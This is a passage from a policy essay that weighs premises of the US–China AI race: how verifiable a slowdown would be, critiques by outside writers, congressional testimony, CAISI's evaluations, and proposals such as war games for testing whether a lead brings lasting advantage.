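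The difficulty of verification depends on what the countries agree to slow down. To verify a limit on the largest training runs, inspectors would have to watch a small number of huge data centres, but they would have little to look at if the limit were on research into better algorithms. Rendall and colleagues, who support cooperation, call verification a key issue and don't claim that anyone has solved it. They warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would make any agreement based on counting chips less and less useful.

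Some cooperation needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because safer Soviet weapons benefited America too. Sharing alignment research with China could also benefit both countries without inspections, though it wouldn't slow AI development in either.

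The premise is rated "supported with caveats" because the argument that a slowdown can't be verified is strong for a broad slowdown but not for a narrow one. The rating would fall if American and Chinese engineers held a joint trial in which each side tried to hide a large training run and the other found it. It would rise if they repeatedly failed to find the hidden runs, or if a lab trained a frontier model on a small cluster that nobody had noticed.

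### Whether decision-makers had to answer a challenge

Outsiders have criticised all of these premises in print. Arbel and Tokson, for example, say the race isn't worth running. But officials can ignore an article, so it tests a policy less severely than a challenge they have to answer.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, publishes a series called the Red Cell, which aims to challenge groupthink in American foreign policy. The series takes its name from a CIA unit created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a Red Cell paper on AI, Burrows argues that the idea of a race comes from winner-takes-all capitalism and doesn't suit a technology that needs collaboration.

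*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that using AI widely matters more than having the best model, and that China may be years ahead in adoption. China has 18 fully automated port terminals, and in one survey 72% of people there said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies.

Klaassen and McDonald still advise the West on how to win, so their criticism is more about which race to run than whether to race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly replace the single race with at least five, including races to use AI in the economy and in national security. These are useful criticisms of the goal of reaching AGI first, but all four writers were outside government, and no official had to reply.

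Congress has heard at least one witness contradict part of the case for racing. In testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House select committee on China that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". The hearing was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so its members probably saw China as a determined rival. They could question him, but they didn't have to change their view or explain why they kept it. His point was about China's intentions and didn't address whether a lead would last.

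CAISI's work comes closest to an official review of these assumptions. The AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI says it also assesses "the state of international AI competition". Its evaluations let officials measure the gap between American and Chinese models instead of guessing. But they can't show whether being ahead would bring a lasting advantage or make anyone safer. Part of CAISI's job is also to advance American leadership in AI.

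The size of the gap doesn't seem to change some people's conclusions. Axios reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared. David Sacks then said that America couldn't risk slowing down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. He had said much the same when he put the lead at six to nine months. His position is consistent if being first brings a lasting advantage, since a smaller lead then makes speed more urgent. But new measurements of the gap can't test his position unless someone also tests that premise.

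The Action Plan contains little sign of such a test. Dodge and Hochberg complain that it mentions China only twice and lacks a geopolitical perspective. They want a tougher policy towards China, but their count also suggests that the plan doesn't examine what kind of race the US is in.

The clearest example of officials testing a claim about the race is still their rejection of Sam Altman's 2017 story about a Chinese AGI project. The officials had access to intelligence, but their check covered only one claim about China.

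A war game could test the premise of a lasting advantage more directly. One team would play a country with a seven-month lead and have to say how it would use that lead, while the other team tried to catch up, steal the technology or threaten war. A member of an official commission could also write a dissent, so that the objections appear in the same document as the recommendation.

People outside government can't tell whether agencies have run such games or written such reviews in secret. Officials could publish the premises a review examined, with a rating for each, without revealing the underlying intelligence.
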